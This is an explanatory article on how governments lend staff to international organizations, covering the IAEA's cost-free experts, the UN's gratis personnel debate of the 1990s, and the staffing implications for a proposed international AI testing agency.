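# Seconded national experts and cost-free experts in international organizations

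## How staff are lent to international organizations

International organizations are bodies that states set up by treaty to do shared work. The best known is the United Nations, and others include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the European Union, whose executive arm is the European Commission. They hire most of their staff directly, but they also borrow people. For example, a nuclear laboratory may lend a physicist, a prosecutor's office may lend an investigator, or a company may lend an engineer. The borrowed person works in the organization's offices and under its managers, usually for a few years at most, while someone other than the organization pays.

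People in that position are the organization's loaned staff, and the government, institute or company that supplies or pays for them is the lender. Most lenders are governments.

### The ordinary official

The ordinary employee of an international organization is an international civil servant. The organization hires, promotes, dismisses and pays this person, using its regular budget, which all member states must fund according to an agreed scale. Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter sets out the principles for UN staff. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General, who heads the administration, appoints staff under regulations set by the General Assembly, where all member states sit. The "paramount consideration" in hiring is efficiency, competence and integrity, but the Secretary-General must also give "due regard" to recruiting from as wide a range of countries as possible.

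Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other authority outside the organization, and must avoid conduct that would reflect on their position as officials responsible only to it. Member states undertake to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them. In its commentary on the article, the United Nations treats the staff's independence as a continuing responsibility. The IAEA's statute has a very similar clause.

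The two promises differ in scope. Officials promise not to take instructions from "any other authority," which is broad enough to include a company. But only member states promise not to try to influence the staff, so a company that lends an engineer has made no promise under the Charter.

An ordinary official can stay independent fairly easily. The organization pays the salary, writes the appraisals and may offer the next post, so a ministry that wants a favour has little to offer or threaten. The protection is imperfect, since officials still have home countries and governments still lobby over senior jobs, but the incentives mostly favour independence. When staff are on loan, those incentives change by an amount that depends on the contract.

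### Two kinds of contract

A loan can take one of two legal forms. A secondee stays employed and paid by the lender. The host organization and the lender sign an agreement on the length of the loan, the tasks and the costs, and the secondee usually signs a promise to take instructions only from the host. A donor-funded official has a staff contract with the organization, and the lender reimburses the cost.

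| | Secondee | Donor-funded official |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the employment contract | The lender and the secondee | The organization and the official |
| Who pays | The lender pays the salary; the host may add an allowance | The organization pays the salary; the lender reimburses it |
| Who can dismiss | The lender; the host can only end the loan | The organization; the lender can only stop the money |
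| Who assesses performance | The host's managers judge the daily work; the lender decides on promotion | The organization's managers |
| Where the next job lies | Usually back with the lender | Open: a regular post, if the official wins one, or a return home |
| Examples | Seconded national experts; type II gratis personnel; cost-free experts who stay on a home payroll | Junior professional officers; cost-free experts with an IAEA contract |

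The names in the last row come from different organizations. A seconded national expert (SNE), usually a national official, works temporarily for an EU institution under rules that the institution sets, while staying on the home employer's payroll. "Gratis personnel" is the UN's name for people whom a government or other body supplies at no charge. Type II gratis personnel are those not covered by another established scheme, such as an internship program, and the UN now accepts them only in narrow circumstances.

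A junior professional officer (JPO) is a young professional who works in an international organization while a government pays for the post, usually for two years. Most governments sponsor their own nationals, though a few also pay for candidates from poorer countries. JPOs are more likely to bring energy and a good degree than a rare skill. Much of the appeal for the sponsoring government is that a JPO who does well is in a good position to compete for a regular post afterwards.

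The IAEA's cost-free experts (CFEs) are harder to classify. A CFE is a specialist whose post a member state pays for, wholly or in part. This definition covers the funding but not the contract, so CFEs appear in both columns.

The form of the loan matters legally. In a bulletin on staff conduct, the United Nations (2002) applied the Charter's standard of efficiency, competence and integrity to everyone employed under the organization's Charter power to hire staff. Staff status depends on this employment relationship, regardless of who provides the money. A JPO with a UN contract is therefore a staff member, with all the duties of Article 100. A secondee has no such contract, so the host must write equivalent duties into the loan agreement and the secondee's own undertaking.

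In practice, donor-funded officials can be almost as dependent on the lending government as secondees, even though their contracts make them formally more independent. A civil servant who takes leave from a ministry to fill a donor-funded post will return to the same job as a secondee would, and has the same reason to keep the ministry content. The lender can also end the post without dismissing anyone, by declining to renew the funding. An official's next job is probably a better guide than their contract to whom they will try to please.

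### Why organizations borrow

The best reason for an organization to borrow staff is to get skills it cannot hire. Some specialists work only in a few national laboratories, police forces or firms, and they may not give up a career there for a fixed-term contract abroad. A loan lets them return to their jobs afterwards. A loan also makes more sense than a permanent post when an organization needs, for example, an expert on one type of reactor for only eighteen months.

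Borrowing staff is also faster than open recruitment, in which the organization has to consider candidates from all its member states and weigh both merit and geography. A lender can propose someone who already does the work at home.

Lack of money may be the most common reason organizations borrow staff. New posts on the regular budget need the agreement of member states, many of which would rather pay less. Under the UN's rules, type II personnel may give urgent help with a new task while the General Assembly is still deciding what resources the task should have. These loans are extrabudgetary contributions, meaning voluntary money or help in kind that a donor gives on top of the regular budget, often for a stated purpose. A lender who pays for one kind of expert and not another therefore helps decide which part of the organization grows.

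Lenders also benefit. A government that lends an official for three years has one of its nationals working there during that time, and then gets back someone who knows how the organization works. These benefits are not necessarily improper, but they mean that a loan is seldom purely a gift, so an organization has reason to examine an offer before accepting it.

The host organization pays no salary for a "cost-free" expert, but it still has to meet support costs, which cover the expert's office space, equipment, travel and administration. Under one UN scheme, the non-reimbursable loan, the lender pays an extra 14 per cent towards office and computer costs and compensation for injury. If a lender pays no such fee, or too small a one, all the member states end up helping to pay for an expert whom one of them chose. The host also loses experience when an expert leaves after two years, and it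 has to start again with the next one.

Staff lent to an international organization may have divided loyalties. Their home government could give them direct orders, but subtler lapses are easier to imagine. A secondee might pass on a draft, or soften a finding that would embarrass a future boss, perhaps without noticing. Suspicion can do damage even when the secondee is perfectly loyal. If a state under inspection believes that the inspectors report to a rival government, it has an excuse to refuse them entry, and their signed undertakings will not persuade it otherwise.

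A government or firm that lends a good specialist loses that person's work but keeps paying the salary. Many poor states cannot afford this, so loaned staff are likely to come from a narrower set of countries than Article 101 calls for. The more an organization relies on them, the less its ordinary recruitment can correct the imbalance.

### The missing AI agency

These arrangements now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because few people can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities. Most of them work for a handful of companies or for national AI institutes, the government bodies that test such models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The most capable models are also often unreleased, as Bello pointed out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (2026), so even a competent outsider may have nothing to examine. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*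 (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) says that most states lack the capacity to meaningfully regulate the most advanced systems. An international agency that wanted to start work soon would have to hire testers away from their current employers or borrow them.

As of early December 2026, no international AI agency with inspection powers exists. People who want one usually cite the IAEA as a model. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) lists the functions that such a body might copy: setting safety standards, inspecting for compliance, sharing information and handling emergencies. It also stresses the model's limits. The IAEA inspects and weighs evidence but cannot punish anyone, and it depends on the UN Security Council and individual governments to act on its findings. An agency built that way has little power beyond the credibility of its findings, so it matters a good deal who its inspectors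 are and who pays them.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is the closest thing to a new agency. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance. The agreement provides only for a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026), so there is no provision for a separate inspectorate.

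In September, a different and largely Western group of leaders, which also included Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, went further. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, which the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. The phrase "explore creating" is cautious, but the missing signatories are a bigger obstacle. By the next day 21 countries had signed, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, as Stanciuc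 reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The United States was much less enthusiastic, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Without American support, an agency would struggle to reach many of the companies whose models it most needed to see and many of the engineers it might want to borrow.

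Two more appeals followed in November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. On 23 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it.

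At the close of the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Reports differ somewhat on how much he asked for. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), from the UN's news service and carried by allAfrica, quoted him asking member states to "begin discussions" and listed common approaches to testing and independent evaluation and oversight among the framework's contents. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold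 governments to the timetable.

Chesterman and Hall want an international AI agency that supports common standards for safety testing and helps governments build their own capacity. They would let a coalition of willing states start it without waiting for a universal treaty. They argue that the agency need not begin from nothing, because the national AI institutes already have a network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing shared methods. The agency would need people to carry out evaluations, and that network is an obvious place to look for the first of them. Chesterman and Hall also want the agency to ensure that such capacity "is not confined to wealthy states", which will be difficult if wealthy states are the ones lending the staff.

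## The IAEA's cost-free experts

The IAEA, which supporters of an international AI agency usually cite as their model, has an orderly system for borrowing specialists. The best-documented part serves nuclear safeguards, the checks the IAEA uses to confirm that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons.

### Safeguards, and who does the research

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. An inspector at a fuel plant counts and weighs the containers of uranium, measures the uranium's enrichment, and compares the results with the operator's records. The IAEA uses cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor the material between visits. Analysts at headquarters in Vienna review satellite images, governments' declarations, technical journals and laboratory results from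 inspectors' samples. In 2022 the IAEA did this work at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

The IAEA's inspection work grew after 1991, when the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq exposed the limits of checking only what a country had declared. Partly in response, the agency developed the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Looking for undeclared material takes people who can recognise a nuclear plant in a satellite photograph or notice an odd purchase in trade records. The IAEA cannot keep enough of each kind of specialist on its permanent staff.

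The IAEA also does little research of its own. Its member states see its job as applying safeguards, and they prefer to develop new equipment and methods themselves. In 1977 the United States set up the first Member State Support Programme. Through these programmes, countries give the safeguards department money, equipment, laboratory work, training or people. Twenty-three countries and the European Commission had one by January 2024.

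The other reason for these programmes is money. Since the 1980s the member states have mostly held the IAEA's regular budget to "zero real growth", which means it rises with inflation and very little else. In bad years it rises by less than inflation. In the fifteen months to October 2022, inflation cut the agency's purchasing power by 11 per cent. The IAEA estimated that it needed a price adjustment of 9.9 per cent for 2023, and the member states approved 4.9 per cent. The safeguards department had $160.6 million from the regular budget in 2022 and $27.4 million in voluntary cash, so about 15 per cent of its cash was voluntary. Its dependence on donors was greater than that, because they also gave help in kind, which nobody has valued in total.

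GAO defines a CFE as someone who has a specialized skill not readily available among IAEA staff, or whom the agency's regular budget cannot finance.

### From a list of needs to a person in Vienna

Every two years the safeguards department publishes a list of the work it wants outside help with. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* ("development and implementation support") contains 26 plans on subjects such as satellite imagery, seals, statistics and training. The department put its unfunded needs for those two years at €69.1 million, up by about half from €45.7 million for 2018–2019.

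When a plan calls for outside help, someone in the department writes a task proposal on a form called an SP-1. After the department approves it, a coordination team sends it to one or more national support programmes. The choice depends on what IAEA officials know about each country's interests, priorities and resources. They may say which programme they prefer, and for the American programme they may even name a laboratory. A shared database lets the support programmes see who is doing what.

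The state then decides whether to accept the request. In Britain, the managers of the support programme compare each SP-1 with national capabilities and priorities before accepting or declining it. In the United States, a committee from the Departments of Energy, State and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts requests and approves the funding, and an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory handles the administration.

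Once a state accepts a task, the IAEA appoints a task officer and the support programme names a contact. They agree on a plan, write status reports and meet to review progress. At the end, the task officer records what the task achieved and how the department is using the results. A CFE post also requires choosing an expert, which the safeguards department did in Britain's recent cases. Each of those experts started on a two-year term, which the UK could extend by agreeing to keep paying.

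The IAEA decides what to ask for and whom to appoint, while the donor decides whether the post will exist and how long the money will last. This division is sensible, but it gives the IAEA less control over what it asks for than it seems to. Officials who know what each donor likes have little reason to write requests that every donor will refuse. The accepted tasks therefore show only those of the department's needs that donors are willing to fund, and some needs presumably never reach an SP-1.

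### Three experts from Britain

Britain's support programme dates from 1981. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero pays for it, and the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory (UKNNL) runs it. According to UKNNL's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, the programme gave more than £5 million in cash and in kind to over 35 tasks between April 2021 and March 2024, including three CFE posts.

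One post went to a satellite imagery analyst. The inspection divisions were asking for more imagery than the responsible section could comfortably supply, and the IAEA wanted an experienced analyst who also knew the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes that runs from uranium ore to spent fuel. The analyst started in January 2020, and Britain later extended the initial two-year term by three years, to January 2025. The analyst collected and interpreted commercial satellite images and worked on improving the section's methods.

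An external communications officer followed in March 2023 to deal with the media, draft public information and prepare background material for speeches. A specialist in nuclear material accounting arrived in February 2024 to act as a go-between for the analysts who use the IAEA's databases of declared material and the developers who build them.

Britain had three cost-free experts at the IAEA during the three years covered by the UKNNL report, but on average fewer than one and a half at any one time. The satellite analyst worked for the full 36 months, the communications officer for about 13 and the accounting specialist for two at most, which adds up to a little over four years of work.

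The satellite analyst is the best example of when borrowing staff makes sense. Few people can both read satellite images and tell what a nuclear facility should look like from above, and many of them probably work for governments. The accounting specialist also fits the usual case for a loan fairly well, but the communications officer does not. Plenty of people can write press material, and the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025. It seems more likely that the department had no money for a communications officer than that it could not find one. UKNNL describes CFEs as people who do tasks "for which no resources are available within the Secretariat", which refers to money at least as much as to skill.

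All three were IAEA officials. Britain paid the IAEA the cost of employing them plus overheads, so they were donor-funded officials rather than secondees. UKNNL distinguishes them from the consultants Britain also lends, who may work part-time and are normally paid through their existing employer. UKNNL does not give the overhead rate, so it is hard to tell whether the overheads covered the IAEA's full support costs.

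It also does not give the cost of an expert. Dividing £5 million by 35 tasks gives about £143,000 a task, but the money also paid for laboratory analysis, training courses and satellite images, so this is not the cost of one expert. GAO's figures give only a loose upper limit. The $27.4 million in voluntary cash for safeguards in 2022 paid the salaries of 35 CFEs and 24 JPOs, along with computer systems and training. The average cost of those 59 people must therefore have been less than about $464,000, and presumably much less.

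### How many experts, and who pays for them

A CFE post in safeguards can last from one to seven years. The 35 CFEs in 2022 were few compared with the agency's 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025, but they were spread unevenly across its work. They and the JPOs helped with fuel cycle analysis, training and data evaluation, so some of them were close to the evidence on which the IAEA bases its conclusions about countries.

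GAO's count of CFEs for 2022 appears to be the most recent public one. The IAEA's 2025 staffing report lists regular professional staff by grade and nationality and also covers consultants, but it excludes CFEs. Its companion report on women in the Secretariat excludes both CFEs and JPOs, although it counts other staff paid from voluntary contributions. Governments can find general information about CFEs on GovAtom, the IAEA's portal for member states. The IAEA does publish a total for JPOs. Member states funded 57 of them across the agency between June 2023 and June 2025, one fewer than in the previous reporting period, and sixteen countries have agreements to supply them.

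There is therefore no public breakdown of CFEs by nationality. The closest substitute is GAO's count of the support tasks each programme had under way in 2022.

| Support programme | Tasks in 2022 | Share of 410 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 105 | 25.6% |
| European Commission | 35 | 8.5% |
| France | 29 | 7.1% |
| United Kingdom | 28 | 6.8% |
| Japan | 26 | 6.3% |
| Germany (24), Canada (21), South Korea (18), Sweden (15), Finland (13), Russia (12), Australia (11), Belgium (11), Netherlands (10) | 135 | 32.9% |
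| Argentina (9), Hungary (9), Brazil (8), Czech Republic (8), Switzerland (6), South Africa (5), Spain (4), China (3) | 52 | 12.7% |

The five largest contributors took 223 of the 410 tasks, or 54 per cent. China, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina took 25 between them, or 6 per cent.

Most of the support programmes' tasks provide something other than people, such as a new sensor, a training course or a year of sample analysis. Australia's programme, for example, supports the IAEA through two laboratories that analyse environmental samples. Only three of Britain's 35 or so tasks were CFE posts, and the ratio for the whole department was about the same, with 35 CFEs against 410 tasks. A country could therefore rank high in the table while lending very few experts.

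Even so, the table gives a fair idea of how few governments can lend experts. In June 2025, nationals of 108 of the IAEA's 180 member states held regular professional posts, but only 24 support programmes exist. The IAEA has tried to recruit more, and three rich countries set up the first new ones since 2013: Switzerland in 2021, and the United Arab Emirates and Norway in 2023. Since 2021, the agency has also signed agreements with seven partners outside government, including research associations, think tanks and a Russian nuclear training academy, though GAO did not establish whether any of them gave money.

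The missing nationality figures make it harder to judge how evenly the IAEA's staff are drawn from its member states. The General Conference, where all the member states sit, regularly asks the IAEA to recruit more staff from developing countries and from countries with few or no nationals in the Secretariat. The statistics it receives cover regular staff. By the IAEA's formula, which compares each region's staff with its share of the regular budget, North America was 31 people short in June 2025 and the Far East was 52 short. If the United States and Japan pay for many CFEs of their own nationality, these shortfalls are smaller in practice than the statistics show, but readers cannot check this from the public report.

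### Temporary money for permanent work

The IAEA does not let voluntary money pay for inspections or inspectors' salaries. Its stated reason is that donors can stop giving, and an agency cannot depend on uncertain money for its core function. The rule also has a useful political effect, since no country has to admit an inspector whose salary a rival government pays. (The UN's second inspectorate for Iraq set its own limit on cost-free experts.) But the IAEA's rule also means that the number of inspectors cannot grow faster than the regular budget, which hardly grows.

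The rule does not cover the analysts who support the inspectors, though some of their work is just as permanent. Satellite imagery is one example. British, American, German and Canadian studies established that commercial images were good enough for safeguards, and the IAEA opened its own imagery unit in 2001. Britain lent the new unit an experienced analyst, and from 2003 it helped to buy images. Borrowing was most useful at this stage, when the IAEA was starting work it did not yet know how to do. Yet nearly two decades later the agency asked Britain for another analyst to help "maintain and grow" what was by then an established service. The funding for this analyst was temporary even though the agency had a lasting need for imagery analysts.

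IAEA officials told GAO that the regular budget often falls short of what the safeguards programme plans to do, and that they expect to keep relying on voluntary contributions. Donors, however, have promised very little. The agency's web page for prospective donors, *Member States Support Programmes*, lists "No annual commitments" among the benefits of having a programme, along with the chance to develop a country's own expertise by placing CFEs and JPOs in Vienna. Both benefits appeal to governments, but the lack of an annual commitment makes a CFE a poor way to staff a permanent job.

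The effects of routinely staffing a division with short posts are easier to see in another part of the IAEA, its nuclear security programme. The programme helps countries protect nuclear and radioactive material from theft and sabotage. Some member states think this is a national responsibility and resist spending the regular budget on it, so the programme relies mainly on donations. Voluntary contributions made up 89 per cent of its funding when GAO examined it in 2005 and 82.5 per cent in 2011, as GAO reported in 2013. By 2018 the figure was still 78 per cent.

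In GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2019), IAEA officials said that voluntary money generally supported posts with an initial term of two or three years. This left the division with few long-term jobs and made it hard to retain knowledge and experience. People in those posts tended to look for regular ones elsewhere in the agency. Several staff also had to spend time reporting to individual donors on how their money was used. US officials agreed that the dependence on donors was bad for staffing and said they were open to working with the division to reduce the problem.

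This may not fully apply to safeguards, where the voluntary share of the cash is 15 per cent rather than 78. Ordinary officials also leave, and 249 people left the Secretariat between June 2023 and June 2025, when it had 1,136 regular professional staff in post. A CFE who stays for five years, as the British satellite analyst could, is probably no worse for continuity than many regular colleagues. However, a regular official's post remains after the official leaves, and the IAEA can fill it once it has the money (199 regular posts were vacant in June 2025, some because of budget constraints). A CFE's post disappears if the donor loses interest when the expert leaves.

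### Donors and priorities

Conditions on donations have long been a problem for the nuclear security programme. In 2013 its director told GAO that donors' conditions limited the agency's ability to set its own priorities and send resources where the need was greatest. Officials from one country's mission said their country had given $8 million over four years, all for particular projects in particular countries.

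In 2019, IAEA officials told GAO that donor states may use their contributions to create CFE posts for their own people, and that these posts may not meet the division's needs. Under the SP-1 procedure, by contrast, the IAEA is supposed to make a request before any state offers an expert. GAO does not say how often this had happened or name a case. The United States responded that the division could do more itself, for instance by giving donors plans for its longer-term needs so that they had something more useful to fund.

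That answer was partly fair, because the division had no guidelines for ranking its work. It handled countries' requests as they arrived and as resources allowed, and its officials explained that the member states did not agree on priorities. GAO recommended that the State Department work with the IAEA and its members to produce guidelines, and the department accepted. The department's response is the clearest available example of how a donor can influence priorities through a CFE. In July 2021 State Department officials told GAO that they planned to support a senior CFE inside the division to help plan and prioritize its activities. A CFE supported by the department started there in September 2022, with duties that included improving performance measures.

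The innocent explanation is probably mostly right. The division needed help with planning, as an auditor had publicly said, and the United States offered someone to do it. GAO's account contains no sign that the expert favoured American projects. The division's reporting improved in the same period, and GAO closed all its recommendations as implemented.

The arrangement would be awkward even with a scrupulous expert, though. In 2022 the United States supplied about three-quarters of the voluntary cash that the IAEA received for all its programmes ($89.8 million out of $118.5 million), and it was now also paying for one of the people who would help to rank projects. If a specialist is wrong about a building in a satellite image, a colleague can check the image. Bias in the ranking of projects is much harder to detect, because every ranking favours somebody and most of the arguments for it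 are matters of judgment.

The State Department also told GAO that several donors had met informally with the IAEA to discuss its nuclear security priorities, and that such meetings were more likely to produce good results than negotiation in the Board of Governors, the 35-country body that oversees the agency. That may well be true, given how badly the member states disagree about nuclear security. But donor meetings presumably exclude countries that donate nothing, which can still sit on the Board.

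A better remedy for this kind of influence is to move posts onto the regular budget, and the IAEA has moved some. By May 2024, State Department officials were saying that the division had more regular-budget staff in place of posts that had depended on donations, and that they had lobbied for a more stable budget. Washington deserves credit for pushing for a change that would make its own money less important.

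### The missing objections

If CFEs gave rich countries improper influence over the IAEA, other member states would probably object. No documented objection by a member state to CFEs as such has come to light. This is not strong evidence that member states are content, because they would most naturally object in a General Conference debate on staffing, where an objection could easily have gone unnoticed.

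The only criticism of cost-free expert posts in GAO's account came from the IAEA's own officials. Governments' complaints were about other matters. Officials from several missions told GAO in 2013 that a new way of planning safeguards country by country lacked objective criteria and might be discriminatory or too intrusive. The dispute over nuclear security is about whether the agency should do that work at all.

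There are plausible reasons why states have objected so little. Cost-free experts in safeguards are few, those on the British model have IAEA contracts, and donors never pay for the inspectors who visit a country's plants. The states most likely to object may also prefer a well-equipped safeguards department funded by others to paying more into the regular budget.

The General Conference has asked the IAEA to identify the nationalities of the consultants it hires, who are outside the regular staff, to duly consider their geographical spread, and to ensure that their work creates no conflict of interest or commercial advantage. The IAEA now publishes their numbers and has strengthened the conflict-of-interest terms in their contracts. Its staffing report mentions no similar request about CFEs.

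## The UN's gratis personnel and the decision to phase them out

Many governments objected to the loaned staff at the United Nations, though none seems to have objected on the record to the IAEA's cost-free experts. By 1996 the UN Secretariat had borrowed more than 400 people, most of them from rich countries. In 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to send most of them home.

### How the Secretariat came to rely on loans

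The UN had long accepted interns, junior professional officers and technical specialists for development projects under established schemes, and called them type I gratis personnel. Governments complained mainly about type II personnel, who came outside any such scheme.

The number of gratis personnel grew with peacekeeping, which cost $3.5 billion in 1994, according to the UN's Controller in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 65th meeting* (1998). Headquarters needed people who could plan missions, arrange ships and aircraft, and settle claims, but the General Assembly had not funded enough posts. Instead, it had passed three resolutions encouraging the Secretary-General to invite governments to lend people at their own expense, as the Netherlands pointed out on behalf of the European Union in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997).

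The UN also took on other new tasks at short notice, including disarming Iraq and setting up two war crimes tribunals, one for the former Yugoslavia and one for Rwanda. The tribunals were slow to fill their posts, so investigators and lawyers on loan did much of the early work. The UN was also short of money, partly because some member states had not paid their dues.

In November 1996 the Secretary-General reported on the practice. According to a press release summarising his findings (United Nations, 1997), managers were seeking free staff to make up for shrinking budgets, and the Secretariat could not have carried out its recent mandates in time without them. By then, free staff were also working in economic research, internal oversight and administration, which were not emergency work.

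On 31 October 1996 the UN had 442 type II personnel.

| Where they worked | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Peacekeeping Operations | 141 | Military planning and logistics |
| Commission for disarming Iraq | 112 | Inspection and destruction of weapons |
| Department of Humanitarian Affairs | 66 | Disaster relief and mine clearance |
| Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | 55 | Investigation and prosecution |
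| Tribunal for Rwanda | 32 | Investigation and prosecution |
| Elsewhere | 36 | Various, including procurement and research |

Developed countries had supplied 80 per cent of the UN's gratis personnel. A trust fund to pay for military officers from developing countries had brought in only four people. The imbalance was worst at the tribunals. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) lists 34 gratis personnel at the Rwanda tribunal in March 1997. Fifteen were from the Netherlands, which also paid for six Canadians, so the Dutch government was apparently supporting more than half of them.

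Governments nominated the people they lent, and the Secretariat mostly accepted them without independently checking their background, qualifications, experience or performance. A department could arrange a loan through an exchange of letters, and some of those lent had no individual agreement with the UN. Most were secondees. The Secretary-General concluded that Article 100 did not apply to them and that they were not accountable to him, although those who had signed an undertaking had very similar duties.

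Turkey disputed this in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1997), arguing that its four officers in the peacekeeping department worked under UN supervisors and answered to them. But Turkey also mentioned that the UN's military adviser sent the Turkish government a yearly performance report on each officer. Any reward for an officer's work had to come from that government.

### What a free officer cost

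The Secretary-General calculated that governments were paying their 124 military officers on loan at peacekeeping headquarters about $12.5 million a year, or roughly $101,000 each. This did not include the UN's own spending on the officers.

| UN spending | Per officer | All 124 officers | Running total as a share of salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office space, equipment, administration and other support | $17,900 | $2.22 million | 18% |
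| Official travel and daily allowances | $2,000 | $0.25 million | 20% |
| One-time costs such as furniture, computers and building work | $12,800 | $1.59 million | 32% |

The Secretary-General put the final share at 33 per cent, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. The one-time costs are the weakest part of the calculation because he treated them as annual costs, although a desk and a telephone line can last longer than a year. If they lasted two years, the UN's total would be about 26 per cent of salaries.

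The UN normally charged lenders 13 per cent of salaries, plus 1 per cent in some cases for injury compensation. On salaries of $12.5 million, the 13 per cent charge would have raised about $1.6 million. Support and travel alone cost almost $2.5 million, so the other member states would have had to cover more than $800,000 a year even if every lender had paid in full.

Some governments that lent staff refused to pay the 13 per cent charge. They argued that the UN was already getting expertise and saving a salary. Turkey added that the UN would have had the same overheads whoever did the work. The United States thought it unrealistic to charge a government for help that the UN had requested and the government was already funding. It also complained that the charge had no proper legal basis for type II personnel and that the UN applied it arbitrarily. The Secretariat had sometimes waived the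 charge on its own initiative, which made the complaint about arbitrariness hard to answer. The General Assembly had adopted the 13 per cent rate in 1980 for a different purpose, to recover the overheads of development projects that donors funded voluntarily.

Cuba replied that lenders could reasonably pay, because they got back someone with training and first-hand knowledge of the UN. Japan thought it unfair that all member states should share the indirect costs.

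The refusing governments were right that a loaned officer cost the UN far less than an employee. The UN paid only for a loaned officer's workspace, but it would also have paid the salary of an officer it hired. However, a loan also let a single government choose who filled the post, and this was the main point of dispute.

### The argument about equality

The Assembly's Fifth Committee, where all member states discuss budgets and administration, debated gratis personnel in March 1997. Conrad Mselle, chair of the advisory committee that examines the Secretary-General's budget proposals for the Assembly, warned that using free staff to solve budget problems could "distort the international character of the Organization and the equality of Member States".

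Normally, all member states share the cost of a task that the Assembly has approved, and people from any of them can compete for the jobs. If a government supplies the worker instead, there is no open recruitment, and only governments that can afford to keep an officer in New York on a home salary can fill the job. Because the work still gets done, member states presumably feel less pressure to fund the post in the next budget, and the loan continues. States that could not afford to lend anyone still help pay the support costs.

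Mselle's committee wanted budgets to show every position, however it was funded, and wanted the Secretariat to fill approved positions through normal recruitment. If a government still donated staff for budgeted work, Mselle thought the UN should count their value as income and reduce every member's bill, which would have spread the benefit to all members instead of one beneficiary the donor chose.

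The strongest support came from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 132 developing countries. Their spokesman, Daudi Mwakawago of Tanzania, objected to a system that had "virtually excluded" developing countries, though he said he did not question the integrity of the people on loan or their governments' motives. Nationals of the group's members held only one of the 63 gratis positions at the tribunals. In peacekeeping they held 32 of 125, even though developing countries had contributed thousands of troops and the UN owed them millions of dollars.

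Mwakawago also complained that the governments pressing hardest for a smaller UN budget saw little wrong with gratis personnel. Some of these personnel had represented the Secretary-General in talks with member states. Others had moved into regular UN jobs, in some cases without proper recruitment, while the UN was making its own staff redundant. The group wanted the Assembly to approve the use of gratis personnel in every case.

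Cuba went much further and accused some governments of using loans to infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain sensitive information. It named no case but cited the Secretary-General's finding that some governments, when he asked them to suggest candidates for vacant staff posts, had said they would rather lend people. This is weak evidence of spying, since a government might simply want its officers back, but it undermines the claim that loans were just a stopgap for posts the UN could not fill.

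The president of the UN staff committee thought that the loyalties of gratis personnel would "logically lie" with whoever paid them. Turkey answered that more than a million military personnel had served in peacekeeping operations to member states' satisfaction, and that it saw no reason to trust a few officers at headquarters less. The comparison is not very convincing, because officers in New York may help to write the plans that soldiers in the field mostly carry out. Some of the other gratis personnel worked on the UN's purchasing.

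The United States was the most forceful defender of the loans. Its representative, Karl Inderfurth, argued that serving military officers had knowledge that others lacked, and that normal recruitment would have been too slow for urgent missions. He feared that Mselle's proposals could end the use of gratis personnel and push the UN above its budget ceiling. The United States was willing to have the budget list all the posts, but treated this as a separate matter from making member states pay for them. Listing the posts would have made the loans more visible without replacing any of them. Inderfurth conceded that some gratis personnel were doing jobs that regular staff could do, and that it was anomalous for international civil servants to report to them.

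The European Union argued that special circumstances or requests from the Assembly explained almost all the loans. It opposed a limit on the share of people on loan in any one unit, and it wanted the UN to charge lenders support costs only for work outside the UN's approved programmes. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, accepted that loans should be temporary and exceptional. The three countries wanted annual reports and performance appraisals, but also wanted the Secretary-General to be free to borrow people in an emergency without asking first.

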